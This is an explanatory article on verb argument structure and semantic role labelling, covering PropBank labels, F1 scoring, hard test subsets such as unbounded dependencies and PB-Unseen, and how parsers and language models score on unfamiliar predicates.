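# Language models and unusual argument structure: failures on hard cases and what benchmark scores show

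## What argument structure is and how models are tested on it

The argument structure of a verb, or of another word that names an event, is the set of participants it takes and the role each one plays. "Give" takes a giver, a gift and a receiver, while "sleep" takes only a sleeper. Linguists study argument structure because it connects grammar and meaning. It matters to engineers because software that handles text has to work out who did what to whom. Researchers also often use it to test language models, which are programs that learn to predict words by training on large amounts of text. Models that score well on ordinary newspaper sentences often do much worse on sentences whose argument structure is rare, new or reversed. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sentences were in the test and what the model had to do with them.

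### Predicates, arguments and roles

A predicate is a word that names an event or state and requires participants. Most predicates are verbs, but some are nouns or adjectives. The noun "purchase" in "the purchase of the stock by XYZ corporation" names the same event as the verb "bought" in "XYZ corporation bought the stock", and the adjective "afraid" is the predicate in "afraid of bears". An argument is a phrase that names one of the participants, and its semantic role is the part that participant plays. In "John broke the window", John is the agent (the doer) and the window is the patient (the thing affected).

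Grammar alone does not settle the roles, so a program that found every subject and object correctly would still have to work out each one's role. In "The window broke", the window is the subject, but the same thing has happened to it as when it is the object of "broke". Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) give a harder example in *The Proposition Bank* with the verb "play". A sergeant can play taps (a bugle call), taps can play quietly in the background, and the sergeant can also play a beat-up old bugle. The object can be a tune or an instrument, and the subject can be the player or the tune.

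A phrase near a verb can be an argument or an adjunct. In "John opened the window this morning with Mary", an example from *Predicting the Argumenthood of English Prepositional Phrases* (Kim, Rawlins and colleagues, 2019), "the window" is an argument because opening requires something that opens. "This morning" and "with Mary" are adjuncts because a time and a companion could go with almost any event. The distinction is blurry, and the usual tests, such as whether the phrase can be dropped or repeated, often give conflicting results. When Kim and colleagues had 25 people rate phrases on a seven-point scale, the ratings formed a continuum. "Into a frog" in "The witch turned him into a frog" was well towards the argument side, and "in a hurry" in "The children hid in a hurry" was towards the adjunct side. Some of the mistakes a test counts against a model will therefore be departures from a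 convention about where to draw the line.

Many verbs can appear in either of two related patterns, and linguists call the pair an alternation. The textbook example, which Jurafsky and Martin (2023) use in *Semantic Role Labeling*, is "Doris gave the book to Cary" and "Doris gave Cary the book". Other verbs allow only one of the patterns. Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018) note in *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings* that "administer" allows only the first, as in "administer a test to the kid" but not "administer the kid a test", while "charge" allows only the second, as in "charge Jon $50" but not "charge $50 to Jon".

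A verb's meaning partly explains which structures it allows. The linguist Beth Levin, whose 1993 classification of English verbs Palmer and colleagues drew on, noted that "cut" describes a way of acting with a sharp edge, so John can cut at a loaf without succeeding in cutting it. "Break" specifies only the result, so "John broke at the window" is not acceptable. But verbs with similar meanings can still allow different structures. English allows "spray the plants with water" but not "pour the pitcher with lemonade". People and language models therefore have to learn many of these patterns verb by verb.

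The pattern may also contribute meaning of its own. Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Dancing with Deer*, define a construction as a pairing of form and meaning, of any size. "Un-" plus an adjective, as in "unfair", is one. "Let alone" is another. "I doubt you could get Fred to eat squid, let alone Louise" ranks Louise as more reluctant than Fred, though neither "let" nor "alone" expresses a ranking by itself. Sentence patterns are constructions too. In "Ann sneezed the receipt off the counter", the verb ordinarily takes one participant, but readers understand that the sneeze moved the receipt. Linguists who work with constructions attribute that extra meaning to the pattern. Those who attribute all the meaning to the verb need a second dictionary entry for "sneeze", and another for every other verb used this way.

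### One sentence, labelled and scored

Semantic role labelling is the task of marking each predicate's arguments and their roles. The best-known English scheme for it is PropBank, which Palmer and colleagues built. Because linguists have never agreed on one list of roles for all verbs, PropBank numbers the roles separately for each sense of each verb. The entry for one sense is called a frameset. "Decline" has one frameset for income that declines by 42% and another for a spokesman who declines to comment. Arg0 is generally the agent-like participant and Arg1 the patient-like one, while the meanings of higher numbers vary by verb. Labels that begin with ArgM mark time, place, manner, negation and other modifiers that can go with any verb.

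The table shows the labels for the predicate "accept" in one of PropBank's example sentences, "He wouldn't accept anything of value from those he was writing about". "Writing" is also a predicate, and annotators label its arguments separately. The last column gives an imaginary system's answers.

| Phrase | PropBank label | What the label means here | System's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | Arg0 | the acceptor | Arg0 |
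| would | ArgM-MOD | modal verb | ArgM-MOD |
| n't | ArgM-NEG | negation | ArgM-NEG |
| anything of value | Arg1 | what he might accept | Arg1 |
| from those he was writing about | Arg2 | the people it would come from | ArgM-DIR (direction) |

The usual scoring rules come from a 2005 competition with 19 entrants, described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2005 Shared Task* (Carreras and Màrquez, 2005). An argument counts as correct only if the system identifies both its exact words and its role. The verb is not scored, since the system receives it as input. Precision p is the share of the system's arguments that are correct, recall r is the share of the true arguments that the system found, and F1 combines them as 2pr / (p + r).

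The imaginary system marked five arguments and got four right, so p = 4/5. The sentence has five true arguments, of which it found four, so r = 4/5 as well. F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.8. The one wrong role lowered both precision and recall, because it counts as a false answer and as a missed argument. If the system had left the last phrase unlabelled, precision would have been 4/4 and F1 about 0.89. If it had instead misplaced one boundary and merged the last two phrases into a single Arg1, precision would have been 3/4, recall 3/5 and F1 about 0.67.

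"Would" and "n't" are very easy to label correctly. Without them, the system has two of three participants right, and the same mistake lowers F1 to 0.67. Scores for a whole corpus pool these counts across all sentences, and some labels are much more common than others. In the competition's training data, Arg0 and Arg1 together make up about 61% of the labelled arguments, and Arg3 about 1.4%. A system could get every Arg3 wrong with little effect on its overall score.

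### Annotated corpora and the models that learn from them

An annotated corpus is a body of text that people have labeled. PropBank uses Wall Street Journal articles whose grammar other researchers had already marked. A rule-based program first labeled the roles, and annotators then corrected its labels by hand. The corrected labels are used both to train models and to check their answers.

Before training a model on such a corpus, developers now usually pretrain it, which means training it to predict hidden or upcoming words in a very large amount of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the annotated corpus, which adjusts its internal weights so that the correct labels become more probable. In *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026) fine-tune BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018. The input is the sentence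 followed by the predicate in question, and the output is a label for every word.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The researcher writes instructions in ordinary language, perhaps with some solved examples, and the model writes an answer. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate version around Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The model first copies out the sentence with symbols around each predicate, then copies it again for each predicate with tags around that predicate's arguments. A search program looks up relevant dictionary entries to include in the prompt, and the model then has to check and revise its own answer. Li and colleagues ran the procedure both with the weights frozen and with fine-tuning.

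Failures mean different things for prompted and fine-tuned models. In PropBank, Arg2 of "accept" is the person a thing comes from, which can't be guessed from general knowledge. A prompted model may therefore understand the event but still fail because it has not learned PropBank's numbering. Fine-tuning removes this source of error but makes the model depend on what the training corpus happened to contain.

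### Ordinary test sets and hard subsets

Researchers normally hold back part of the corpus and test on that. The 2005 competition used 39,832 sentences from one newspaper for training, 1,346 for tuning and 2,416 for testing. Such a test set is in-distribution, meaning that its sentences come from the same mix as the training data, so most of its verbs and patterns have already appeared in training. The organisers added 426 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from other sources, as an out-of-distribution test. But a new source changes the subject matter, vocabulary and style together, so researchers can't tell from a lower score which of these changes caused it.

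A hard subset is a group of test items that researchers select either because the items have a property that is rare or absent in the training data or because models fail on them. These two selection methods support quite different conclusions.

Building by property means choosing the property first. Orlando, Conia and Navigli (2023), in *Exploring Non-Verbal Predicates in Semantic Role Labeling*, collected the example sentences that PropBank prints with its framesets. They then set apart the predicate senses, more than 4,000 of them, that never occur in OntoNotes 5.0, the largest hand-labelled corpus for the task, and called the set PB-Unseen. No model had a say in which items went in. A low score on PB-Unseen is therefore evidence about unseen senses, as long as its sentences resemble the ordinary ones in other respects. (They may not, quite. Lexicographers pick examples to display the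 range of a verb's patterns, and news text has no such purpose.)

The other way to build a hard test set is to run one or more models over a large pool of items and keep those they get wrong. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. But a model used for the selection will score zero if it answers the same way again, and another model with the same overall accuracy but different mistakes will look much better. The selected items are also more likely to have wrong labels. Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, 30 of them mislabeled, and a model's answers disagree with the labels on 100. If the model answered those 30 correctly, they make up 30% of the selected items. People need to recheck sets built this way before anyone draws conclusions from them.

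When researchers choose by property, the property is usually one of these five.

1. The predicate is unseen. If the training corpus never contains "spatchcock", then "Ann spatchcocked the chicken" tests whether a model can assign roles without having met the verb's labels. The verb may still occur many times in the text used for pretraining, so some researchers prefer a nonce verb, an invented one, as in "Ann florped the chicken".
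2. A known verb appears in a new pattern, as when Ann sneezes a receipt off a counter.
3. A known word or type of phrase appears in a new position. If "walrus" has only ever been a subject in training, "Tom saw the walrus" tests lexical generalisation, the handling of a known word in a position where it was not seen before. Structural generalisation is the same thing for a type of phrase: the training data has "Tom saw the dog on the mat", with "on the mat" attached to an object, and the test has "The dog on the mat saw Tom".
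4. The roles run against the usual order. English sentences tend to begin with the doer. "Subcontractors will be offered a settlement", adapted from PropBank's newspaper text, begins with the receiver and never mentions the doer. A sentence can also keep the normal grammar and go against the normal course of events, as in "The postman bit the dog".
5. The predicate is not a verb. Orlando and colleagues give the headline "Sensational robbery at the bank during the night: two suspects on the loose!", in which "robbery" is the predicate, the suspects are the agents, and a system that looks only for verbs finds no crime at all.

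The categories overlap. A noun predicate may also be one that never occurred in training, and a known verb used in a new pattern often has its roles in an unusual order.

### Inference, minimal pairs and word probabilities

Role labels are one convention among several, and researchers often want a test that does not depend on them. One such test is natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "Doris gave Cary the book", the sentence "Cary received something" follows, "Nobody gave Cary anything" contradicts it, and "Cary enjoyed the book" does neither. This task can test whether a model has the roles right without requiring it to produce labels such as Arg2.

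Swapped roles complicate this, though. Strictly, "Cary gave Doris the book" contradicts the original only if both sentences describe the same occasion, since the book might have gone back and forth. A dataset's designers have to decide whether to assume this and tell their annotators.

A minimal pair is two sentences, usually one acceptable and one not, that differ only in the feature under test. *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs each. A program generated the pairs from linguists' templates, and crowd workers checked them. Argument structure is one of the benchmark's 12 categories.

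The test compares sentence probabilities, so the model doesn't have to answer a question. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. The model passes on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) instead uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so that length alone doesn't lower a sentence's score. Its sample pair is "Craig explored that grocery store" and the unacceptable "Craig explored that grocery stores".

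Why should probability have anything to do with grammar? Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a wildly improbable string in 1957 and perfectly grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a formal answer. They treat the probability of a string *s* as the sum, over possible messages *m*, of the chance that someone wants to convey *m* and puts it as *s*:

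$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g} P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here *g* is 1 if the speaker follows the rules of the language and 0 if the speaker slips, which happens with a small probability ε. Let *K* be the number of different slips available. A grammatical sentence then has a probability of about (1 − ε)P(m), and a version of it with one error has about ε(1 − ε)P(m)/K. The ratio of the second to the first is ε/K, which does not depend on P(m). The faulty sentence should therefore be less probable than the grammatical one by roughly the same factor, however odd the message is.

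The cancellation works only if both sentences carry the same message. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". People talk about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. If the second message is more than K/ε times as probable as the first, the ungrammatical sentence gets the higher probability even though the model has made no grammatical mistake.

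Tests of argument structure constantly compare sentences with different meanings, because changing the verb in a pattern changes what the sentence is about. They also need care when both sentences are acceptable. If a model assigns a higher probability to "Sam gave the children presents" than to "Sam gave presents to the children", this indicates a preference between wordings but doesn't show whether the model treats either as unacceptable.

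Leivada and colleagues (2024) reject the method outright. They object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison is already unlike them, and that a probability threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that their formula predicts no such threshold, because when sentences are about different things, differences in the probability of their messages outweigh the effect of an error. They also advise against asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, because a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical" could have learned the same sentence structure and would still fail the question.

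That defence applies to the method, but individual pairs can still be bad. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The labels can also be doubtful. Kann and colleagues generated pairs from short word lists, and one of their sets labels "Betty draped the blanket over the couch" acceptable and "Betty draped the couch with the blanket" unacceptable. But people do speak of a coffin draped with a flag, so a model that preferred the second sentence might well be right.

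## Hard subsets of annotated corpora

By the late 2000s the best English parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, scored over 90% on the standard test. The test used held-out Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, the hand-annotated corpus on which PropBank builds. Because a single score combines every kind of phrase, and most phrases are easy, Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009), in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, built a separate test from sentences in which an argument is separated from its verb.

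### Arguments far from their verbs

In "the paper which I wrote", the paper is the thing written, but the usual object position after "wrote" is empty. Linguists call this position a gap, and they call the link between the gap and the displaced phrase an unbounded dependency because any number of clauses can come between the two, as in "the paper which Ann said Tom believed I wrote". A parser that misses the link also misses one of the verb's arguments.

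Rimell and colleagues chose seven constructions with gaps and gathered about 100 sentences for each. Four are relative clauses: "the paper which I wrote", "the paper I wrote", "the instrument that measures depth", and the free relative in "I heard what she said". The other three are questions about an object ("What did you eat?"), right node raising, in which two joined phrases share material at the end ("Mary saw and Susan bought the book"), and subjects that belong to a clause inside another clause ("the responsibility which the government said lay with the voters").

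For every construction except questions, they searched the treebank's gap annotations for candidates and checked each one by hand. Roughly half of these sentences come from the Wall Street Journal, outside the sections many of the parsers had trained on, and half from the Brown corpus. The questions come from a question-answering competition. The test set has 80 sentences per construction, 560 in total, and no parser influenced which sentences were included.

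A parser got credit if it connected the right two words and its label at least distinguished a subject from an object. This score measures only recall, so a program that linked every word to every other under every label would score 100%. To guard against this, Rimell and colleagues ran each parser in its ordinary mode, assuming that its developers had already measured its precision on full corpora. The parsers described grammar in such different ways that the researchers matched most of the output to the annotations by hand.

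The table gives the percentage of links that each of five parsers recovered. *End-to-end Graph-based TAG Parsing with Neural Networks* (Kasai, Frank and colleagues, 2018) tested the neural parser in the last row on the same sentences nine years later.

| Parser and year | Object relatives ("which I wrote") | Object questions | Right node raising | Embedded subjects | All seven constructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
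| RASP (2006) | 16.5 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| DCU (2004) | 23.1 | 27.5 | 40.8 | 5.9 | 35.7 |
| Stanford (2003) | 22.0 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 10.6 | 38.1 |
| C&C (2007) | 59.3 | 27.5 | 49.4 | 22.4 | 53.6 |
| Enju (2005) | 47.3 | 32.5 | 47.1 | 32.9 | 54.4 |
| Kasai and colleagues (2018) | 72.5 | 56.3 | 47.1 | 49.4 | 64.9 |

Some of the differences between the parsers come from their design. C&C and Enju use grammars that represent gaps explicitly. RASP has no record of which verbs need an object, so it may not detect that one is missing. On relative clauses without "which", RASP and the Stanford parser each recovered 1.1% of the links.

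The low scores on questions have a different cause. On the same sentences and with the same grammar, C&C recovered 81.2% of the question links instead of 27.5% when it used a second model, whose developers had added questions to the training data. Questions like "What did you eat?" are rare in newspapers, so a parser trained on newspapers had few examples of the pattern to learn from. A low score on a hard subset can thus reflect a gap in the training corpus, and a modest amount of the right data may fix it.

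Some errors on a hard subset do not come from the property that defines it. Rimell and colleagues examined C&C's errors on their development sentences, where it missed 59 of 174 links. In 24 cases it assigned the wrong pattern to the word next to the gap. For example, it treated "submit" as a verb without an object, and its training data had no instance of "imagined" in the pattern of "shadows that they imagined were Apaches". In another 21 cases it attached a phrase to the wrong word, a common error in sentences of any kind. In a passage about buckets of water from a spring "which he poured into the copper boiler", it made the spring the object of "poured". The other 14 errors came from wider confusion in the surrounding sentence. These last two groups, more than half of the errors, were not failures to handle gaps as such.

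These constructions are not especially rare when counted by sentence. Subject relatives such as "the instrument that measures depth" appear in 7.4% of the treebank sentences that Rimell and colleagues examined, and the other constructions from the treebank each appear in 0.4% to 2.8%. But they make up only a fraction of a percent of all the links between words, so a parser can get most of them wrong without visibly lowering its overall score. Users would notice the errors sooner. Rimell and colleagues imagine a system that is asked what frogs eat and answers "Herons" because it has taken the frogs for the food.

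The 2018 parser did much better on most constructions. On ordinary newspaper text it connected 93.3% of words to the right governing word. It scored 64.9 overall on the unbounded dependencies, about ten points above Enju, with the largest gains on object relatives and object questions. On right node raising it scored 47.1, the same as Enju and slightly below C&C. Kasai and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the construction is rare in the training data and partly because of limits in how their type of grammar analyses it. The comparison across years is a little rough, because they replaced the hand matching with an automatic conversion of their parser's output.

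Right node raising was also hard for semantic parsers, which output a representation of a sentence's meaning instead of its grammar. *A Comparative Analysis of Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Semantic Parsers* (2019) compares neural parsers with ACE, a parser that relies on a grammar fixed in advance, on ten phenomena that Bender and colleagues collected in 2011. All the parsers did markedly worse on right node raising and on two other constructions whose linked words are very far apart. On other items the two kinds of parser had opposite weaknesses, so difficulty depends partly on how a system got its knowledge. ACE handled the "it" that refers to no participant, as in "It is clear that Ann left", because its grammar fully covers that use, while none of the neural parsers was competitive. ACE made errors on constructions its grammar does not cover, including some relative clauses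 without a pronoun.

### Predicates missing from the training corpus

The verbs in these tests were mostly familiar to the parsers, which failed on the positions of the arguments. Role labellers also have to handle many predicates that never appear in their training corpus. Orlando and colleagues measured this problem with PB-Examples, a collection of dictionary examples, and PB-Unseen, the subset they took from it for senses absent from OntoNotes.

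The OntoNotes test set contains 2,490 framesets, while PB-Examples contains 7,481, of which 4,001 are in PB-Unseen. The gap is widest for adjectives, with three framesets in OntoNotes and 1,599 in PB-Examples. A labeller could therefore fail on every adjective with almost no effect on its OntoNotes score.

Orlando and colleagues trained CN-22, a state-of-the-art labeller from 2022, once on the verbs in OntoNotes, once on the nouns, and once on both. The scores below are F1 for the roles.

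| Test items | Trained on verbs | Trained on nouns | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, verbs | 84.7 | 11.2 | 84.7 |
| OntoNotes, nouns | 16.4 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| OntoNotes, all | 80.2 | 16.2 | 84.1 |
| PB-Examples, adjectives | 25.1 | 5.4 | 25.6 |
| PB-Examples, all | 49.6 | 22.1 | 55.2 |
| PB-Unseen, verbs | 25.6 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| PB-Unseen, nouns | 6.8 | 29.1 | 17.8 |
| PB-Unseen, adjectives | 16.5 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
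| PB-Unseen, all | 26.1 | 16.3 | 28.5 |

Trained on verbs, CN-22 scored 84.7 on verbs and 16.4 on nouns. A person who can say who bought what in "XYZ corporation bought the stock" has no trouble with "the purchase of the stock by XYZ corporation", but the labeller had learned to find buyers before a verb and purchases after it, and in a noun phrase the participants turn up in "of" phrases, "by" phrases and possessives. (The verb-trained version still scored 80.2 on OntoNotes as a whole, because the corpus has so few nouns that name events.)

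Training on both verbs and nouns seems to repair the damage, but the system learned about each separately. On adjectives, which neither training set contained, the combined version scored 25.6 and the verb-trained version 25.1. If the system had learned something general about how predicates relate to their participants, adding nouns should have helped more with adjectives. Orlando and colleagues could not add adjectives to the training data because they knew of no PropBank training corpus that includes them.

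The version trained on both scored 84.1 on OntoNotes, 55.2 on PB-Examples and 28.5 on PB-Unseen. Unfamiliar predicates may not explain the whole decline, because dictionary examples also differ from news text in other ways. PB-Examples mixes familiar and unfamiliar senses, so the estimated effect of the change in text depends on what share of the arguments belong to unseen senses. If half do, the model must score around 82 on the familiar half to reach 55.2 overall, which would make dictionary examples nearly as easy as news. If only a third do, it scores around 69 on the familiar part, and the change in text alone lowers the score by about 15 points. Slightly over half of the framesets are unseen, which favours the first estimate but doesn't settle the question, because common senses may have more examples each.

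On PB-Unseen, the system has to choose the sense of a predicate before labelling its roles. For unseen verbs, the version trained on verbs scored 46.8 at this choice, while the version trained only on nouns scored 62.0, even though its training was less relevant. A likely reason is that PB-Unseen leaves out every sense that OntoNotes contains. In financial news, for example, "decline" usually means to fall or to refuse, and on this test the usual meaning is always wrong. A system that has learned to prefer the usual senses of verbs therefore loses points. The same may be true of nouns, where adding verbs to the training data lowered the role score from 29.1 to 17.8. The test thus combines wholly new words with rare senses of common words, and a preference for common senses, which is useful in ordinary text, lowers scores on the rare ones.

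### How much of the failure lies in the labels

PropBank's role numbers add to the difficulty. A labeller can make a reasonable guess at Arg0 and Arg1 for a new verb, but nothing it has learned about Arg2 carries over, because the role changes from verb to verb. Arg2 is the source of the thing accepted for "accept" and the instrument for "break". PropBank also doesn't link the noun entry for "theft" to the verb entry for "steal". Some of the errors on PB-Unseen are therefore failures to guess an arbitrary number, and they don't show whether the system worked out who did what.

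Orlando and colleagues tested this by changing the labels. VerbAtlas is a different dictionary, which groups verb senses with similar meanings into broad frames and uses one set of roles, such as Agent and Patient, for all of them. The choice of dictionary made little difference on ordinary text. On OntoNotes sentences whose labels could be translated among four dictionaries (7,336 for training and 906 for testing), CN-22's role F1 was 88.1 with PropBank labels, 89.7 with VerbAtlas labels, and between the two with FrameNet and VerbNet labels.

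Challenge-SRL, a set of difficult cases, has 288 sentences drawn at random from PB-Unseen, 96 each with verb, noun and adjective predicates. Three experts labelled every sentence with both PropBank and VerbAtlas roles. Working separately, they disagreed on 32% of the annotations, and discussion reduced this to 6%. The initial disagreement matters when interpreting scores on the set, since a single careful expert would also have fallen well short of 100.

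| Predicates in Challenge-SRL | Role F1, PropBank labels | Role F1, VerbAtlas labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 5.5 | 47.0 |
| Nouns | 2.1 | 44.2 |
| Adjectives | 10.8 | 36.8 |

(The paper also prints a pooled PropBank score of 54.2, which must be a mistake, because a pooled F1 can't exceed the highest of its parts.)

The table's PropBank scores are hard to take at face value, so they are weak evidence that almost all of the PropBank failure is a failure of labels. The sentences are a random sample of PB-Unseen, where the version trained on verbs and nouns scored 28.9 on verbs, and random sampling shouldn't lower that to 5.5. New annotation, stricter matching or a different training set could each account for the drop, which the paper does not explain. A more cautious comparison, between VerbAtlas's 47.0 and the 28.9 from the larger test, suggests that the shared roles add roughly 18 points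 on unseen verbs. The gain on nouns is larger, at about 26 points (44.2 against 17.8).

Even so, 47.0 is far below the 89.7 that CN-22 reached with VerbAtlas labels on ordinary text. Using role names that mean the same thing for every verb recovers part of the loss, but a gap of more than 40 points remains. Some of that gap may come from disagreement over the correct answer, since the experts often differed at first, but probably not most of it.

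CN-22 also labelled VerbAtlas roles much better than it chose VerbAtlas frames. For nouns, its F1 was 44.2 on roles and 17.7 on frames. VerbAtlas was designed for verbs, and Orlando and colleagues had to extend it to nouns and adjectives through links in WordNet, a database of word meanings, so the system had no list of permitted frames for each noun. It often chose the wrong frame but still identified the agent, because VerbAtlas uses the same role labels, such as Agent, across frames.

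A separate program for choosing word senses, not built for role labelling, scored 31.7 at choosing VerbAtlas frames on the challenge set, against 26.0 for CN-22. Taking the correct answer whenever either program gave it would have scored 41.5. Some of the knowledge about rare words that the role labeller lacked was thus already available in other tools in 2023.

### Credit for roles under the wrong verb sense

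With PropBank labels, choosing the wrong sense makes the role labels wrong too, but the usual scoring programs ignore this. In *PriMeSRL-Eval*, Jindal, Rademaker and colleagues (2022) examined the scoring scripts from the 2005 and 2009 competitions. The 2005 script doesn't check the sense at all. The 2009 script checks only the sense number, so it counts "sell.01" as a match for "buy.01".

Suppose a system labels "Yesterday, John bought a car" with the frameset "sell.01", John as Arg0, the car as Arg1 and "yesterday" as a time. Arg0 of "sell" is the seller, so these labels mean that John sold the car. The 2009 script marks the sense and all three roles correct. Jindal and colleagues' stricter measure marks the sense wrong and accepts only the time, because "yesterday" is a time whatever the verb. A system that relied on these labels would have no answer to the question "Who bought the car?"

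One labeller from 2021 assigned "overheat" the frameset "soothe.01", which means nearly the opposite, and assigned "peeling" in "peeling row houses" the frameset "peer.01". The 2009 scoring script counted both as correct.

Jindal and colleagues rescored four leading systems from 2021 and 2022. Role F1 fell by 2.2 to 3.0 points on Wall Street Journal sentences and by 6.1 to 9.4 points on out-of-domain sentences. The order of the systems also changed. Two that had tied at 83.0 on the out-of-domain set scored 76.9 and 74.1 after rescoring.

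The correction is thus largest where the sentences are least like the training data. Under the standard, lenient script, the 2021 labeller's score fell by 7.6 points between the two test sets, from 89.5 to 81.9. Under the strict measure, it fell by 14.1 points, from 86.6 to 72.5. The standard script therefore underestimated this labeller's drop on unfamiliar text by nearly half.

The strict measure can also reject labels that are probably right. When the 2021 system labelled "stare" as "look.01", it chose the wrong frameset, but the person looking is presumably Arg0 either way, so rejecting the Arg0 label seems harsh. Jindal and colleagues also accept that scoring each step separately helps developers see which step went wrong. But the strict figures are the better guide for comparing a system's performance on ordinary and hard sentences. How much the strict measure lowers scores depends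 on the test. On the 2005 data, which gives systems the verb and does not score its sense, it lowered them by less than one point, and only because of how it handles split arguments and pronouns that refer back to an argument.

### Language models as role labellers

The results so far come from systems built for parsing or labelling. Language models trained on far more text might cope better with unfamiliar predicates. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on the English data of the 2009 competition. The model tags arguments with the help of dictionary entries, then checks its own answer. The table compares it with a 2020 labeller that uses the much smaller BERT.

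| System | Predicates given in advance? | Wall Street Journal F1 | Brown corpus F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based labeller (2020) | Yes | 91.77 | 85.13 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024), fine-tuned | Yes | 91.89 | 86.05 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024), frozen | Yes | 4.43 | 5.58 |
| BERT-based labeller (2020) | No | 88.70 | 79.90 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024), fine-tuned | No | 89.07 | 81.14 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024), frozen | No | 2.17 | 3.01 |

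Fine-tuning raised the scores by 78 to 87 points, to slightly above those of the older system. Both systems' scores drop by about the same amount on the Brown corpus, roughly six points when the predicates are given and eight or nine when the system has to find them. The fine-tuned model was much larger and had much more pretraining, but it hardly narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. Like most earlier researchers, Li and colleagues did not score the choice of verb sense. A role could therefore count as correct even if the model had not identified what the verb meant, and the six-point gap might well be larger under a stricter measure that also required the correct sense.

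Llama 3 8B's low frozen scores probably reflect the answer format more than a failure to understand who did what. The 2009 data attaches each role to a single head word, so the expected answer for "the old red car" is just "car", and a model not trained on the corpus would have little reason to answer that way. On a different corpus, where the answer is the whole phrase, the same frozen model scored 18.91. A 2023 study that Li and colleagues cite gave ChatGPT similar solved examples for each sentence and reached 84.80 on the Wall Street Journal set, so a good prompt can close much of the gap without changing the weights.

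The dictionary entries also helped. On a Chinese newspaper corpus, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 Alibaba model, scored 88.31 with the full procedure and 80.39 without the entries or the self-checking. This fits the evidence from VerbAtlas that role labelling partly involves looking things up.

FrameNet allows a closer test of unfamiliar items. This dictionary groups predicates that describe the same type of situation into a frame and names the roles, called frame elements, separately for each frame. In "Your contribution to Goodwill will mean more than you may know", the noun "contribution" evokes a frame with a Donor ("Your") and a Recipient ("to Goodwill"). Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025), in *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, gave language models the definitions of a frame and its elements, then had them list the elements for a marked word. An element counted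 as correct only if the model copied its words exactly.

With prompting alone, GPT-4o (2024) scored an F1 of 59.2, DeepSeek V3 (2024) 54.8 and GPT-4o-mini (2024) 47.1. GPT-4o-mini rose to 76.8 after fine-tuning on FrameNet's 3,353 training sentences. It gained about 30 points by learning the annotators' habits, such as which optional phrases to mark and where a phrase ends, since such a small corpus can hardly have taught it much about the meaning of English. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 72B (2024), scored 79.4, and the best earlier system without a large language model scored 75.5.

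Devasier and colleagues then separated out the test items that training had not covered. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in 2024, scored 78.5 on the whole test set, 70.8 on frames absent from the training sentences, and 51.5 on frame elements absent from those sentences.

Phi-4 lost under eight points on unseen frames, which is the best evidence here that a fine-tuned language model can handle new predicates. That loss is much smaller than CN-22's fall to 28.5 on PB-Unseen, but Phi-4 was given the definition of each new frame, whereas CN-22 had to label new predicates using role numbers whose meanings it was not given. Many of the new frames also contain familiar elements such as Time or Agent. The comparison supports the earlier suspicion that much of what PB-Unseen measures is missing dictionary knowledge.

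Even with definitions, the model lost 27 points on unseen elements, scoring 51.5. That is close to the 50.8 that Phi-4 scored on the whole test set after fine-tuning on only 1% of the data. Devasier and colleagues think that unseen elements tend to be specific to their frames and that sentences mark them with subtler clues. These elements are new to the model, and they might have been difficult to find even with plenty of training. Withholding a common, easy element from training would separate the effects of novelty and difficulty, but their experiment wasn't designed to do that.

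Language models may encode more about frames than their extraction scores reflect. Devasier and colleagues also used role-finding to choose among possible frames for an ambiguous word. They fine-tuned Phi-4 on both correct and incorrect candidate frames, to teach it to leave a frame empty when the sentence didn't fit, and then took the frame for which it found participants. This method chose correctly for 86.2% of ambiguous words, against 85.0% for the best earlier system. Chundru, Poddar and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?*, found that language models can write coherent definitions of frames. *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* (2025) compares how models such as GPT-4o judge the role a participant plays with how they judge properties associated with roles, such as whether the participant acted on purpose. The two kinds of judgement agreed as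 linguistic theory predicts, even though the models did less well than human annotators.

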